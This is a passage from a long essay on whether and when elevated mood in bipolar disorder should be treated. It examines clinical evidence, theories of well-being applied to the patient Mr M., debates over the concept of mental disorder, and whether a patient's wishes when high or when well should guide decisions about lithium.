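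The physical measurements are mixed. Some brain-scanning studies found stronger responses to smiling faces in areas related to reward, and others found no difference. In an experiment on how much people startle while viewing pictures, diagnosed patients didn't differ from healthy people when the pictures were positive. Much of the best evidence comes from students who have never had an episode, many of whom never will. In one study, middle-aged patients in remission reported less joy than healthy people, perhaps because of their drugs or because years of illness had left them with less reason for joy.

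Even if the pattern is real, it may not be a fault. A person who feels content while watching a neutral film has made no mistake about the world. The American philosopher Jerome Wakefield, whose work Gruber draws on for her idea of dysfunction, argues that a condition is a disorder only if something is failing to do its natural job and the failure is harmful. Gruber's experiments bear on the first requirement, but for evidence of harm she has to rely on what happens later. In one study she cites, patients who reported more joy had more severe manic symptoms six months afterwards. If that link holds, persistent joy matters as an early warning of mania, which is the escalation argument again. Gruber also points out that some routes into mania have little to do with feeling good, and that nobody had yet studied whether the milder highs of hypomania are harmful in the same way.

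She describes the persistence as a lasting trait that patients have even between episodes. So if the feeling were reason enough to treat, clinicians would have to treat the ordinary good moods of people who are well. They would also have to tell the woman in the Yale study who wondered whether she was allowed to "just" be happy that she was not.

### Hypomania that does no harm

Suppose a woman of fifty has had a cheerful, productive fortnight once or twice a year since her twenties. She has never been manic or depressed, she has no debts, and her husband enjoys these periods. Most of the reasons for treatment hardly apply to her. Twenty-five years without mania make escalation unlikely, the expected depression hasn't come, and her judgement has been sound so far. Even if her good feeling is inflexible in Gruber's sense, it hasn't harmed her yet.

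Under ICD-11 she has no mood disorder, but under DSM-5-TR she could have an "other specified" bipolar disorder, a category that explicitly includes hypomania without any history of depression. Neither manual requires a doctor to treat her.

Guidelines are more cautious. NICE recommends taking the person's preferences into account and offering one of four antipsychotics to anyone with bipolar disorder who becomes manic or hypomanic while not on an antipsychotic or mood stabilizer. It makes no exception for mild hypomania. The 2018 Canadian guideline is closer to the evidence. It states that hypomania may cause little or no impairment and can even go with brief periods of better functioning, and it recommends considering drugs when the hypomania is frequent, severe or impairing enough to need them.

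Most people with hypomania who see a psychiatrist have had depressions and therefore have bipolar II. Öhlund and colleagues note that many guidelines extend their advice for bipolar I to this group because there are so few trials. The Canadian guideline is the exception and lists quetiapine, lithium and lamotrigine as first choices for long-term treatment. This gives the doctor some flexibility with a patient who enjoys her hypomanias and dreads her depressions. Depression is by far the larger part of her illness and carries most of the risk of suicide, so she could take lamotrigine to prevent it while watching for signs that the highs are getting worse.

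### Mania without depression

Under both DSM-5 and ICD-11, people who have manias and no depressions are diagnosed with bipolar I. David Ho, whose episodes came without depression, and Lindsey therefore share a diagnosis with people who spend a third of their lives depressed. Trisha Suppes, a Stanford psychiatrist who worked on the mood disorders section of DSM-5, told Scientific American that there was very limited discussion of a separate category for mania without depression, because the onset and course of the illness didn't seem very different.

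*Unipolar Mania*, a review, lists studies in which the share of bipolar patients who have mania without depression ranges from 1.1% to 47.2%. Some studies counted anyone who had had one mania and no depression so far, while others required three or more manias over several years. The second approach is better because depression can come late. David Solomon and colleagues found 27 people with mania and no history of depression among 229 bipolar patients, and followed them for up to 20 years. Only seven stayed free of depression throughout. Most people who have had only manias will therefore probably have a depression eventually, and it takes decades to find out who won't.

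For the few people who have mania without depression, the risk of depression is not a good reason for treatment, and the risk of suicide is a weaker one. Jules Angst and colleagues combined nine population studies from five countries and found that people with mania alone were less likely to have attempted suicide or to have anxiety than people with both kinds of episode. Reviews have also found that they have fewer recurrences, better recovery and less social impairment, but more psychotic symptoms. Treatment may also be less effective for them. In three studies, people with mania alone responded less well to lithium than people with both kinds of episode. One of these studies, by Olcay Yazici and Sibel Çakir, compared 34 patients with mania alone with 87 who had both, and found no such difference for valproate.

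Another reason to treat mania is the harm it does while it lasts. Lindsey has been in hospital five times and in jail more than once. She came to accept treatment after a jail counsellor read her a description of mania, and she now takes olanzapine, although she describes it as "a dose of sadness, hunger, fatigue and pain." The case for treating her rests almost entirely on what happens to her and her family during a mania, and it would be just as strong if no depression ever followed. This reason applies much less to Ho, who has mostly kept out of trouble and whose impairment was slight enough in some episodes that they might count as hypomania.

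### People who manage without drugs

Some people with bipolar disorder take no mood stabilizer and rely on sleep, routine and early warning signs. The follow-up that Edge and colleagues cite gives some support for cutting back on activity when a high begins. The strongest evidence that warning signs help comes from a British trial by Alison Perry and colleagues (1999), who taught about half of 69 patients to recognize early symptoms and get help quickly. A quarter of the trained patients had a manic relapse within 65 weeks, while a quarter of the others had one within 17 weeks. The training made no difference to depression. But patients received it on top of their normal care, and the help they got was usually medical, so the trial supports catching a high early more than it supports doing without drugs.

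Someone who has been well without drugs for a year may be managing the illness or may be between episodes. Before starting lithium, about 39% of Tondo and colleagues' patients went a year without a new episode, but fewer than 9% went ten years. On lithium, the figures were about 64% and 26%. These patients all eventually came to a specialist clinic for treatment, so the sample leaves out people who do well on their own, and the true ten-year figure without drugs is probably higher.

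The type of disorder matters more than whether a patient has had one good year. In the Swedish study, half of the bipolar I patients had no more admissions after stopping lithium than before, a better result than many doctors would predict. But two years later half of the group was taking another mood stabilizer, so many of them were not managing without drugs.

People who stopped the drug without talking to a doctor had more admissions than those who had talked to one. They may have done worse because nobody was monitoring them, or because they were already becoming manic when they decided they didn't need the drug. In the second case, the decision to stop was itself an early symptom, which would have been hard for them to recognize.

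## Is a person in a mild mania better off?

Most reasons for treating an elevated mood concern its consequences. Even if a patient thinks all of its risks are worth taking, his doctor can still claim that he would be better off without the mood. That is a claim about well-being, the philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the person living it. The philosopher Andrew Moore and the psychiatrists Tony Hope and K. W. M. Fulford tested such claims against the case of a real patient in *Mild mania and well-being* (1994).

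### Mr M.

The patient, Mr M., alternated between refusing lithium and being willing to take it. His desires and aims in life were radically different on and off the drug. Moore and his co-authors call his unmedicated state mild mania, and a clinician today would probably call it hypomania.

Asking Mr M. again didn't help, because his answer changed with his state. His doctors would at least have known what he wanted if he had refused steadily, and they could have pointed to his regret if he had regretted every refusal.

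Moore and colleagues asked which state was better for Mr M on each of the three main theories of well-being. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theory holds that it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Objective theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not he wants or enjoys them. Moore and colleagues concluded that none of the three dealt adequately with Mr M's case.

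They also recommend using mild mania, a real condition, to test theories that philosophers usually test on invented cases. But a counterexample refutes a theory only if people are sure of the right verdict, and it is far from clear what was best for Mr M. His case is more useful for showing what each theory would need to add than for refuting any of them.

### A year with treatment and a year without

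The 1994 paper objects to hedonism on the grounds that people feel more pleasure when they are mildly manic. If pleasure is what makes a life good, Mr M. is better off in that state, and a hedonist doctor should leave him alone. Perhaps she should even want her other patients to be in the same mood.

A hedonist has a fairly easy reply. On this view, how well off someone is depends on the pleasure and suffering in their whole life, so a good month has to be weighed against the bad months that come with it. The highs may or may not be worth having, depending on the overall balance.

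Suppose a woman scores her weeks on a scale where 0 is neutral. An ordinary week is +4, a high week +8 and a depressed week −5. With treatment she has 52 ordinary weeks, which makes 208. Without it she has 20 high weeks, some number *d* of depressed weeks, and ordinary weeks for the rest of the year:

20 × 8 + (32 − *d*) × 4 − 5*d* = 288 − 9*d*

The untreated year totals 216 points with eight depressed weeks, which is better than the treated year's 208, but with nine it totals 207, one point worse.

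Only the differences between her mood scores matter here. Each high week scores 4 points higher than an ordinary one and each depressed week 9 points lower, so one depressed week cancels out two and a quarter high weeks. Adding the same number to every week's score would not change the comparison, because both years have 52 weeks.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the drug flattens her ordinary mood to +3, the treated year is worth only 156, and treatment wins only from 15 depressed weeks. A few other changes are just as reasonable:

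| Change to the example | Depressed weeks needed for treatment to win |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| The drug flattens ordinary mood to +3 | 15 |
| Suffering counts double, so a depressed week is −10 | 6 |
| Half of the high weeks are irritable or mixed and score 0 | 1 |
| The drug prevents all the highs but only half of the depressed weeks | 18 |
| The drug prevents all the highs but only a quarter of the depressed weeks | Treatment never wins |

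The last two rows matter for lithium, which is less effective against depression. A drug that removed the highs and left every depression in place would make her 80 points worse off whatever *d* was. In the last row, she would need 36 depressed weeks for treatment to leave her better off, but she has only 32 weeks a year when she is not high. The third row reflects some philosophers' view that pain is worse than equally intense pleasure is good.

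Twenty high weeks is also far more than the average for people with bipolar II. For someone with one high week a year, a single depressed week is enough to make the calculation favour treatment. At the other extreme, *d* is 0 for people who have mania without ever being depressed, and Scientific American puts their number in the hundreds of thousands.

The sum assumes that the scores are known, but the patient has to supply them, and she has to decide about treatment while in one of the moods she is scoring. A woman who is high may remember her ordinary weeks as +2. For a hedonist, the right score is how a week felt at the time, but nobody choosing whether to take a drug can know that for both years.

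The scoring also separates episodes from the rest of the year too sharply. Porter (2023), in the philosophy doctoral thesis *Autonomy as an Ideal for Neuro-Atypical Agency*, points out that many people with bipolar disorder have manic or depressive symptoms outside any episode, and that an episode is only a time when symptoms cluster and become severe enough to qualify. Some weeks scored +4 would therefore be worse than that, and a few might be better.

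The comparison also depends on measuring over a single year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that one can judge how well a life is going at a particular time or how well it goes as a whole, and that at least one philosopher thinks only the second makes sense. Over a whole life, rare disasters count for more. Suppose the woman would otherwise have 30 more years at 208 points each, or 6,240 in all. An untreated year that added one percentage point to her risk of suicide would lower her expected total by about 62 points, most of the 80 she gains from her highs. It is doubtful, though, that lithium would remove that risk.

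The sum also leaves out how those weeks went for her husband. That is right if the question is only about her well-being, since what is good for her and what is morally good are different things. But a doctor or relative deciding what to do would have to count his well-being too.

A hedonist might accept all these corrections and add more pleasures and pains to the sum. Other philosophers object that even a longer sum would leave something out. In *Can Feeling Too Good Be Bad?* (2011), Gruber divides the disturbance of positive emotion in bipolar disorder into its degree, its type and the context in which it occurs. A hedonist can count only the degree directly. Joy at a funeral counts as much as the same joy at a wedding, unless it leads to less pleasure or more pain later.

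### Wanting different things on and off lithium

Desire theory is hard to apply to Mr M. because his desires depended on whether he was taking lithium. If getting what he wants is good for him, then going without lithium is good for him when he refuses it, and taking it is good for him when he is willing. Moore and colleagues conclude that desire theories suggest an unending cycle of treatment and non-treatment would be in his best interests.

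They present this as a reason to reject the theories. A determined desire theorist could accept the cycle, since some people change their lives with the seasons. It would be a hard way to live, though, with a risk of new episodes each time the person stopped the medication, and more blood tests and another search for the right dose each time they restarted it.

Desire theorists have several ways to avoid the cycle. Many count only informed desires, so a man who wants to drink from a glass does not benefit from drinking if he doesn't know it contains poison. This restriction works badly here, because Mr M. had lived in both states and probably knew more about each than his doctors did. One could reply that his wishes were never fully informed, since nobody who is high remembers very vividly what it is like to be low, but people in an ordinary mood have the same trouble remembering what it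 is like to be high.

Another way is to count only what people want for their lives as a whole. That would exclude whims that come with a high, such as a sudden wish to buy a boat, but it would not settle Mr M.'s case, because his aims in life changed too.

A desire theorist could also add up all the desires a person ever has and give more weight to those that are stronger or last longer. But treatment affects how long a person's medicated and unmedicated desires last. If Mr M. takes lithium for nine months of the year, the wishes he has on it outweigh those he has off it, and if he takes it for three months, the reverse is true. The theory's answer would then depend on the decision it is supposed to guide.

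The strength of desires counts in favour of highs, since people who are high tend to want more things and want them badly. But many of these wants don't last. Someone who longs in March to open a restaurant may no longer want one when the lease starts in May, and getting it then does him little good. So a high may well produce more disappointment than fulfilment, though this is much less likely for someone who wants to dance every night and write poems, and does both.

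### Goods that don't depend on mood

To judge Mr M.'s case by an objective theory, someone has to decide which goods each of his two lives contains and how much each good counts. One could try the short list that the British philosopher Brad Hooker gives in *The Elements of Well-Being*: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He leaves out the appreciation of beauty and a morally good life.

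Two doctors could agree on every item in Hooker's list and still disagree about Mr M. Pleasure favours a pleasant high. Achievement could favour either mood, as it did for Schou's artists, and so could friendship, because some people feel closer to others when they are high and some lose friends. Knowledge would favour the ordinary mood if the high brings false beliefs. Autonomy is in dispute. Elliot Porter (2024) argues in *Mania, Urgency, and the Structure of Agency* that the greater threat to it comes from other people, who fail to recognize distinctively manic agency.

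Objective theorists also disagree about whether the goods count separately. Some think pleasure benefits a person only when he takes it in something worthwhile. On that view, a hypomanic man's delight in his friends counts fully, but feeling marvellous alone about nothing in particular is worth little or nothing. Hooker rejects this requirement and treats the goods as separable, so on his view even empty euphoria is worth something, though it may be worth less than what it displaces.

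Moore and colleagues have a different objection, that an objective theory in a form that would apply to Mr M. carries a substantial risk of paternalism, or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. For example, a doctor who believes that steady work and a calm marriage are objectively better than exuberance can tell a patient that he is wrong about his own life. The patient has no obvious way to answer, because the theory doesn't depend on what he wants or enjoys.

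This objection is weaker than the other two because it concerns how doctors might use the theory, not whether the theory is true. Someone can think that Mr M. would be better off on lithium and that nobody should make him take it, just as most people let a friend marry someone they think is a bad match. The risk is still a good practical reason for doctors to be wary, especially since their own list of goods is likely to favour the habits of people like them.

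The 1994 paper then looks more briefly at autonomy, rationality, personal identity and illness, and finds no straightforward solution in any of them. Rationality is the least promising. It can rule out the preferences of a patient whose beliefs are delusional or whose plans are self-defeating, but a man in a mild mania may reason perfectly well from what he then cares about. Rationality could settle which of his two sets of aims to follow only if one of them failed some test of reason, and caring more about excitement than security fails none of the usual ones. Illness looks more useful, because it is the reason doctors are involved at all.

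### Whether calling it an illness settles anything

The journal published two replies. The first, David Seedhouse's *The Trouble With Well-Being* (1994), appeared in the same issue and, judging by its title, finds the problem in the concept of well-being itself. Philosophers who work with practitioners make a related complaint today. Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes one who calls the three main theories "pretty much unusable in practice" because they lack bridge principles, rules that connect an abstract theory to something observable or measurable. Mr M.'s case supports this, because a hedonist needs to know how many points a week of hypomania is worth, and hedonism provides no way to work that out.

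The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt replied in 1995 and moved the discussion from well-being to health. He separated three questions: whether mild mania is an illness, whether it significantly reduced Mr M.'s health, and whether a doctor should recommend lithium to him. He answered yes to the first and thought the second needed a closer look at Mr M.'s state of mind and general situation. He argued that even if the answer to both were yes, it would not follow that a doctor should recommend lithium, because other considerations, especially ethical ones, also count.

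The middle question makes sense only on a theory like Nordenfelt's, in which health is roughly a person's ability to reach the goals that matter most for a minimally happy life. On this view, someone can have an illness, such as a mild skin complaint, and be nearly as healthy as before. The theory helps a doctor more than the three theories of well-being do, because she can ask what Mr M. is still able to do. But it defines health by a person's own goals, and Mr M. had one set on lithium and another off it. A man whose goals on lithium require long, reliable working days may become unable to work such days when he stops taking it, but by then his goals no longer require them.

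The American philosopher Christopher Boorse agrees with Nordenfelt about treatment, though his theory is completely different. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), he argued that calling something a disease is a theoretical judgement, which doesn't imply that the person needs treatment, and that needing treatment doesn't imply having a disease. For Boorse, a disease is roughly a failure of some part of the body or mind to work as it normally does in the species, which a biologist could establish without asking whether it bothers anyone. Nordenfelt's *Understanding the Concept of Health* (2007) describes the dispute over whether the concepts of health and disease are as value-free as those of atom, metal and rain. If Boorse is right that they are, Mr M. learns little about what he should do from being told that he is ill. If "illness" includes a judgement of harm, calling him ill comes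 closer to a recommendation, but anyone who does so must first show the harm, which again requires asking whether he is worse off.

The best-known attack on value-free definitions is a parody by the British psychologist Richard Bentall. *A proposal to classify happiness as a psychiatric disorder* (1992) suggests adding happiness to the diagnostic manuals as "major affective disorder, pleasant type". In the style of a serious review, Bentall argued that happiness is statistically abnormal, has a distinct cluster of symptoms, goes with various cognitive abnormalities and probably reflects abnormal functioning of the central nervous system. He dismissed the objection that people don't regard happiness as a bad thing, calling it scientifically irrelevant.

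Aphelis, an online archive, quotes Bentall's joking remarks that happy people seem to want to force their condition on unhappy relatives, and that happiness probably poses a moderate risk to life because of its association with obesity and drink. According to Mind Hacks' *A hazy memory of the happiness disorder* (2010), the British press missed the joke, and a former chief executive of the company that publishes the journal came across the proposal in a Philip Roth novel and wondered whether the journal had printed it. Bentall's paper remains one of the journal's most popular articles, second only to a paper on infanticide in the scores that BioEdge's *Is happiness a psychiatric disorder?* reports.

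Bentall meant to show that the criteria psychiatrists used for conditions such as schizophrenia would also make happiness a disorder. Anyone who wants to exclude happiness has to appeal to the fact that people like being happy, and so admits, in Bentall's words, that "value judgment should determine our approach to psychiatric classification". He doubted that schizophrenia was a useful category and preferred to study particular symptoms, so he was probably content for readers to conclude that the criteria were bad.

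Oliver Burkeman, a British journalist who wrote about Bentall's paper on its twentieth anniversary, reports Bentall's point that a person who enjoys mania still has a disorder. If being enjoyable were enough to keep happiness off the list of disorders, it would also be enough to keep euphoric mania off it, and hardly any psychiatrist would accept that. Burkeman thinks the paper was meant to expose the subjective judgements in diagnosis.

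Psychiatrists answer that mania does harm and happiness normally doesn't. This is enough to reject Bentall's proposal, since a few extra drinks are poor evidence that happiness itself is dangerous. But calling something harmful is a value judgment, so the answer accepts his main point while rejecting his conclusion. The psychiatrist Dušan Kecmanović does so openly in *Da li je određenje duševnog poremećaja vrijednosno neutralno* (Is the definition of mental disorder value-neutral?), where he replies to Bentall that values play a significant part in classification and will continue to do so.

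The psychiatrist Robert Kendell had tried to avoid this in the mid-1970s by defining illness as a biological disadvantage, meaning a shorter life or fewer children. IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, presents his account as an answer to critics such as Thomas Szasz, who said that mental illnesses are only departures from social norms. Under Kendell's definition, a pleasant hypomania is an illness if people who have it die younger, whatever they think of it. Bentall's line about obesity and drink fits this test uncomfortably well. A celibate monk would also have a disadvantage under this definition, so someone probably still has to decide which disadvantages matter.

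Wakefield's account of disorder as harmful dysfunction accepts a value judgement about harm and tries to limit it. Mild mania raises the question of how much harm a disorder requires. Wakefield used to require significant harm. According to a commentary on *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, he and a co-author seem in that paper to count mildly harmful dysfunctions as disorders too. The commentator worries that this weakens an advantage the two claim for the account, that it excludes the countless harmless dysfunctions nobody thinks of as disorders. A woman who loses two nights' sleep and gives one embarrassing speech because of hypomania would have had no disorder on the older version, but would have one on the newer version if her mood comes from a dysfunction.

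If the judgment has to involve values, someone must decide whose. Fulford, one of the three who described Mr M., took this up with colleagues in *Looking with both eyes open* (2005). They proposed that psychiatry should openly recognize the role of values alongside facts in diagnosis, and thought this would make the relationship between patients and professionals more equal. The strongest objection is that some disorders may distort the patient's values. If a man thinks while manic that money is meaningless, this may be a conviction or a symptom. Giving his values equal weight assumes it is a conviction, but a doctor who calls it a symptom has assumed the opposite, and in a mild mania there may be little other evidence to decide between them.

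Even a secure diagnosis doesn't settle whether the person is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* notes that people have historically seen mental disorders as at least an unwelcome misfortune, which doesn't describe a hypomania the person values. Keller (2020), in *What does Mental Health have to Do with Well-Being?*, argues that mental health and well-being are related but distinct. By mental health he means positive mental health, which consists of certain mental goods and goes beyond the absence of disorder. Someone can have a lot of it and low well-being, or the reverse, and the two sometimes conflict. So showing that lithium would improve Mr M.'s mental health doesn't show that it would improve his life.

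Martin (1999), in *Depression*, argues that people tend to set the medical view of depression against the moral view, or to replace the moral view with the medical one, and that this hampers thinking about the condition. The same depression may be both a sickness and a source of insight. If depression can have value despite being an illness, a pleasant mood can presumably be worth having even if it is an illness.

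Calling Mr M.'s good weeks an illness tells him that they fit a known pattern, with a typical course and drugs that sometimes change it. That information might well alter his decision, but it would be just as useful to him if doctors called the pattern something else.

### Later theories of happiness

Several newer theories try to explain why a high might be worth less than it feels. In the 1990s the philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed that well-being is authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction with one's life that is informed and autonomous, so satisfaction that depends on a mistake counts for less. When David Ho had his first mania in 1997, he danced to a recording of Bach and felt as if he were creating the music. On Sumner's view, any satisfaction that rested on believing this would not count fully.

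Discounting happiness that rests on false beliefs would justify discounting many manic pleasures. The strongest objection is that the same rule would also discount misery. Depressed people often believe, wrongly, that they are worthless or that everyone dislikes them, and their unhappiness is no better informed than a manic person's joy. Few people think their unhappiness matters less for that reason. If unfounded suffering counts in full, the theory needs a separate reason to discount unfounded happiness.

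The American philosopher Fred Feldman developed versions of hedonism close to this. He treats pleasure as the attitude of being pleased about something, and in one version the pleasure is worth more when that thing is true. This version has the same problem with depression and a further one with hypomania. The sharper senses that Lobban's interviewees enjoyed involve nothing that could be false, so a theory that discounts mistaken pleasures would still count most of the pleasure in a mild high at full value.

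Many social scientists use life satisfaction instead, a person's overall judgement of how his life is going. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, which compares ways of making people happier, argues against this. It claims that life satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from desire theories about one's life as a whole, and that such theories are implausible. If that is right, life satisfaction has the same problem with Mr M.'s changing aims. Mood also affects the judgement. A woman may rate her life 9 out of 10 in her second hypomanic week and 3 out of 10 a month later, even though her job, husband and bank balance have stayed the same.

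The philosopher Daniel Haybron identifies happiness with a person's overall emotional condition. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008) he distinguishes feeling calm and secure, feeling energetic and absorbed, and feeling joyful. Most highs bring plenty of energy, absorption and joy but little calm or security. This matches the contrast that Russell and Moss's interviewees drew between being high and being happy. Of these theories, Haybron's probably best explains how someone can feel wonderful without being happy.

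It is less helpful with a calm high like Ho's, since he would be happy by all three measures. Even for a restless high, the theory needs a reason why peace should outweigh exuberance for someone who prefers exuberance. Haybron's fuller account of well-being adds that happiness should suit the person's nature, but then someone has to decide which mood suits Mr M.'s nature.

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues that a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfil their values over time, provided those values fit together and fit their emotions. Values are steadier than desires, so the theory counts a commitment to one's children but not a wish for a boat. It therefore suits most people with hypomania, who care about much the same things whether high or well and can ask which state serves those things better.

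Mr M.'s case is difficult to judge. Porter's thesis describes how shifts of mood disrupt a person's sense of what is valuable, possible or worthwhile, though he thinks the difference from other people is one of degree. When the shift is small, the values a person holds in both states are enough to judge whether they are better off. When it is as large as Mr M.'s, each state has its own values, and he could fulfill either set reasonably well if the other state didn't keep interrupting.

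## Whose wishes should count, those held when high or those held when well?

A doctor whose patient wants lithium when she is well and refuses it when she is high has to act on one wish or the other. Doctors usually follow the wish she has when well. They can argue that it may be better reasoned, closer to the values she has held for years, or more truly hers. They can also argue that she spends more time well than high, and that she may be grateful for the treatment afterwards.

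These defences are easy to accept when the well person wants treatment, but harder when she still prefers the highs. Suppose Nina has been in an ordinary mood on lithium for three years. She has had one short mania, several hypomanias and several depressions, and she can describe all of them accurately, including the debts. She says calmly that she would rather have the highs back and put up with the rest.

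Real people like Nina are hard to find in the research. For *Living with Manic Experiences*, a thesis in clinical psychology, Jacobs (2009) interviewed six people with bipolar disorder. One of them, whom she calls James, had stopped his medication to stay hypomanic. He said that other people shoot up like a plane and crash when the fuel runs out, while he was learning to hover just above the motorway. But he may well have been hypomanic when he said this. Another participant, Luke, was taking lithium and lamotrigine and said he could imagine experimenting with his medication if he had no responsibilities. He still wanted the highs when well, but being a good father mattered more to him.

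### Better reasoning

A wish deserves less weight if it depends on a mistake about what will happen. *Manic temporality* (Martin, Gergel and Owen, 2018) found evidence that people in acute mania make this kind of mistake by believing they will not be manic again. The study interviewed 12 people with bipolar disorder while they were severely manic. All 12 could describe earlier episodes, and many knew their own warning signs. One said he always knew when a mania was coming, because he became happier, played loud music and bought things. Yet all 12 denied being manic at the time, and almost all denied that they would be manic again, with one saying, "This is a new game now."

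The people interviewed remembered their pasts and made plans, including one to pay for a television licence that week. This contradicts the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski's 1933 suggestion that manic people live only in the present. The interviewees' view of the future was unusual, however, in that they expected it to be wonderful but could say little about how.

To explain this, Martin and colleagues borrow the idea of protention from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. If a pianist breaks off mid-tune, listeners sense the next note without thinking about it. The researchers propose that in mania a similar sense covers the person's whole future and is always good, so evidence that something will go badly has little effect. On this account, people can admit to past manias, which don't threaten the good future, but not to a present one, because they know what their earlier manias led to. The researchers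 argue that a cheerful mood alone wouldn't explain this, because the participants didn't remember their pasts as cheerful.

Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that a patient in hospital who wants to go home has a reason to deny being manic now but not to deny having been manic ten years ago. But this doesn't explain why the future looked golden. The study also had no comparison group, and its participants were chosen because they were good at describing their experiences. Interviews also can't directly detect a sense of the future that people have without thinking about it.

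If the researchers are roughly right, there is good reason to prefer a person's wishes when well about anything that involves risk. That reason is weaker for hypomania, which they didn't study. It also doesn't apply to Nina, who is not manic and remembers what her highs cost. If reasoning and information decide whose wishes count, hers count. A doctor who replied that anyone who wants the highs back must be reasoning badly would be judging her reasoning by her conclusion.

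### Mania as urgency

Porter thinks that mania changes how people handle reasons more than whether they can recognize them. People can normally weigh reasons against each other and ignore many of them, but not in an emergency. A firefighter in a burning library, for example, knows that water ruins rare books but shouldn't stop to weigh that up. Porter argues that in mania nearly everything seems urgent in this way, so an ordinary reason to do something feels like a requirement to do it at once.

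His main example is Kay Jamison, who once bought twelve snakebite kits with a sense of urgency. On another spree she bought about twenty Penguin paperbacks because she thought the penguins could form a colony. She knew her money was limited but couldn't make herself worry about it. The joke about the penguins was a real but small reason to buy the books, and she treated it as decisive.

Porter holds that a person is autonomous only if she can respond to reasons, she watches for signs that she has misjudged them, and other people recognize her as someone with a view. He thinks manic people keep the first ability, since they respond to real reasons even if they give them the wrong weight. As evidence of the second, he points out that they explain their projects at length and are frustrated when nobody follows. He takes this to mean that they hold themselves answerable for their views. They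 may do it badly, but he compares them to free people who grew up in slave-owning societies, whom we still treat as responsible agents even though their upbringing trained their moral sense badly.

The weak point is the second requirement. People can explain themselves for hours without listening to an objection. The 12 patients interviewed knew the warning signs of mania yet didn't apply them to themselves, which looks like a failure of the watchfulness that Porter relies on. But they remembered accurately and could make sensible plans, and the researchers found no general collapse of reasoning.

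So a doctor could listen to a manic patient about what is worth having but discount her predictions. She may be right, for example, that her marriage is stifling, but she is probably wrong that the money will come from somewhere.

### Whether anyone listens

Porter's more surprising claim in *Mania, Urgency, and the Structure of Agency* is that the greater threat to a manic person's autonomy comes from other people. His example is Olga Blum, a patient of the Swiss psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger. Binswanger gave her Goethe's *Faust* to read, and she said she was lucky that Goethe had lived before her, because otherwise she would have had to write it. Binswanger was struck by her confidence that she could have, and Martin and colleagues built their account of the manic future partly on Binswanger's reading. Porter suggests that she may simply have been praising the book, as one might say of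 a good friend that if he didn't exist someone would have to invent him. If her listeners hear only grandiosity, they prevent her from doing something as ordinary as recommending a book.

Porter argues in *Agency and the Manic Point of View* that a person can raise an idea with others, or object to what they do, only if they see her as having a perspective of her own. In *Bipolar Autonomy*, he calls a manic person's autonomy "lumpy", meaning that it reaches unusually far in some respects and falls short in others, and he argues that it is still worth having.

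Whether lack of recognition is the greater threat depends partly on what autonomy means. Porter counts recognition as part of autonomy, so a person whose views are ignored has less autonomy by definition. If autonomy is instead an ability that doesn't depend on recognition, ignoring people may be unjust but doesn't reduce their autonomy. Porter also offers no way to compare the two threats. A man who sells his house during a mania has probably lost more control over his life than he would by being misheard for a few weeks.

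The claim is more convincing about the time after the mania. A person's reputation for being mad may outlast the high, and people may doubt what she says even when she is well. If Nina, for example, tells her psychiatrist that she prefers the highs, he may record that she has poor insight, although she has no symptoms and has made no factual mistake.

### Long-held values

Another way to rank wishes is to ask which fit a person's long-held values. This gives no clear answer for people who, like Mr M., have no single set of such values. He valued his family highly on medication but found them dull off it. Porter discusses a man in a bipolar support group who thought that the disorder didn't fully explain anything he did but was involved in all of it. He couldn't be sure that any of his values were free of it.

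New values do not always count for less. Porter cites the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who discusses a Mr Lazaroff, whose emotions in the last months of his life had all come to centre on staying alive. Jaworska thinks that this concern spoke for him, however recent it was. Porter extends this to mood episodes, arguing that what a person cares about in a high speaks for her for as long as it lasts. He admits that the cases differ, because a dying man's new concern is unlikely to fade, while a manic one usually does.

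That difference matters for any decision whose effects outlast the mood. A hypomanic woman's wish to paint all night can count even if it is gone by morning, but her wish to sell her flat should count only if she will still have it when the buyer moves in. Nina's wish to stop lithium meets this standard, because she has valued her highs for most of her adult life, in every mood except depression.

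### Which mood is really me

Patients often ask which of their moods is the real one. Several of the people Jacobs interviewed called their mania "it" and said that it ramped up or got out of control. Some switched mid-sentence between "I" and "it", and Jacobs suggests that they were unsure whether the mania was part of them. She also thinks that speaking of it as separate relieved them of guilt. One woman, Vivian, was relieved to hear that the cause was biochemical, because that meant she had not wanted it to happen. Pronouns are weak evidence, though, since people also say "it got out of hand" about situations they caused themselves.

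For others, mania brought out a self they preferred. James mostly used "I" when describing his highs and complained that a doctor had wanted him to accept life as a "steady Eddie". People's reasons for identifying with a mood or rejecting it may have little to do with which mood is authentic. They may disown a mania because they hurt their family during it, or identify with it because ordinary life bores them.

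In *Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity* (2014), the philosophers Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope examine what makes a trait authentic, drawing mostly on studies of people with bipolar disorder and anorexia. They reject the view that a trait is authentic just because the person wholeheartedly endorses it, and argue that an adequate account must include some idea of a true self. A man with bipolar disorder may wholeheartedly endorse his recklessness in March and his caution in May, so he can't tell from endorsement alone which is authentic.

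But the idea of a true self doesn't help Nina's doctor either unless he can find out what her true self is like. Porter notes that the values people have in an episode don't usually feel foreign to them, and that mania often feels like a discovery. Jamison asked herself which of her moods was really her, and answered, "Probably a bit of both, hopefully much that is neither." If a doctor insists that the calm self is the true one, he needs evidence beyond the fact that it is calmer. Nina says she is most herself when she is high, and though she may be wrong, her doctor has no good way to show it by appealing to authenticity.

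### Time and hindsight

The well person's wishes can't get their authority from how long the person is well. Counting time would usually favour the wishes people have when well over those they have when high. But people with bipolar II can be depressed for as much of the time as they are well, so counting time would sometimes favour the wishes they have when depressed, including a wish to be left in bed or to die. Few people would accept that. Counting time also gives no reason to override Nina's wish for the highs, since she is well most of the time and wants them then.

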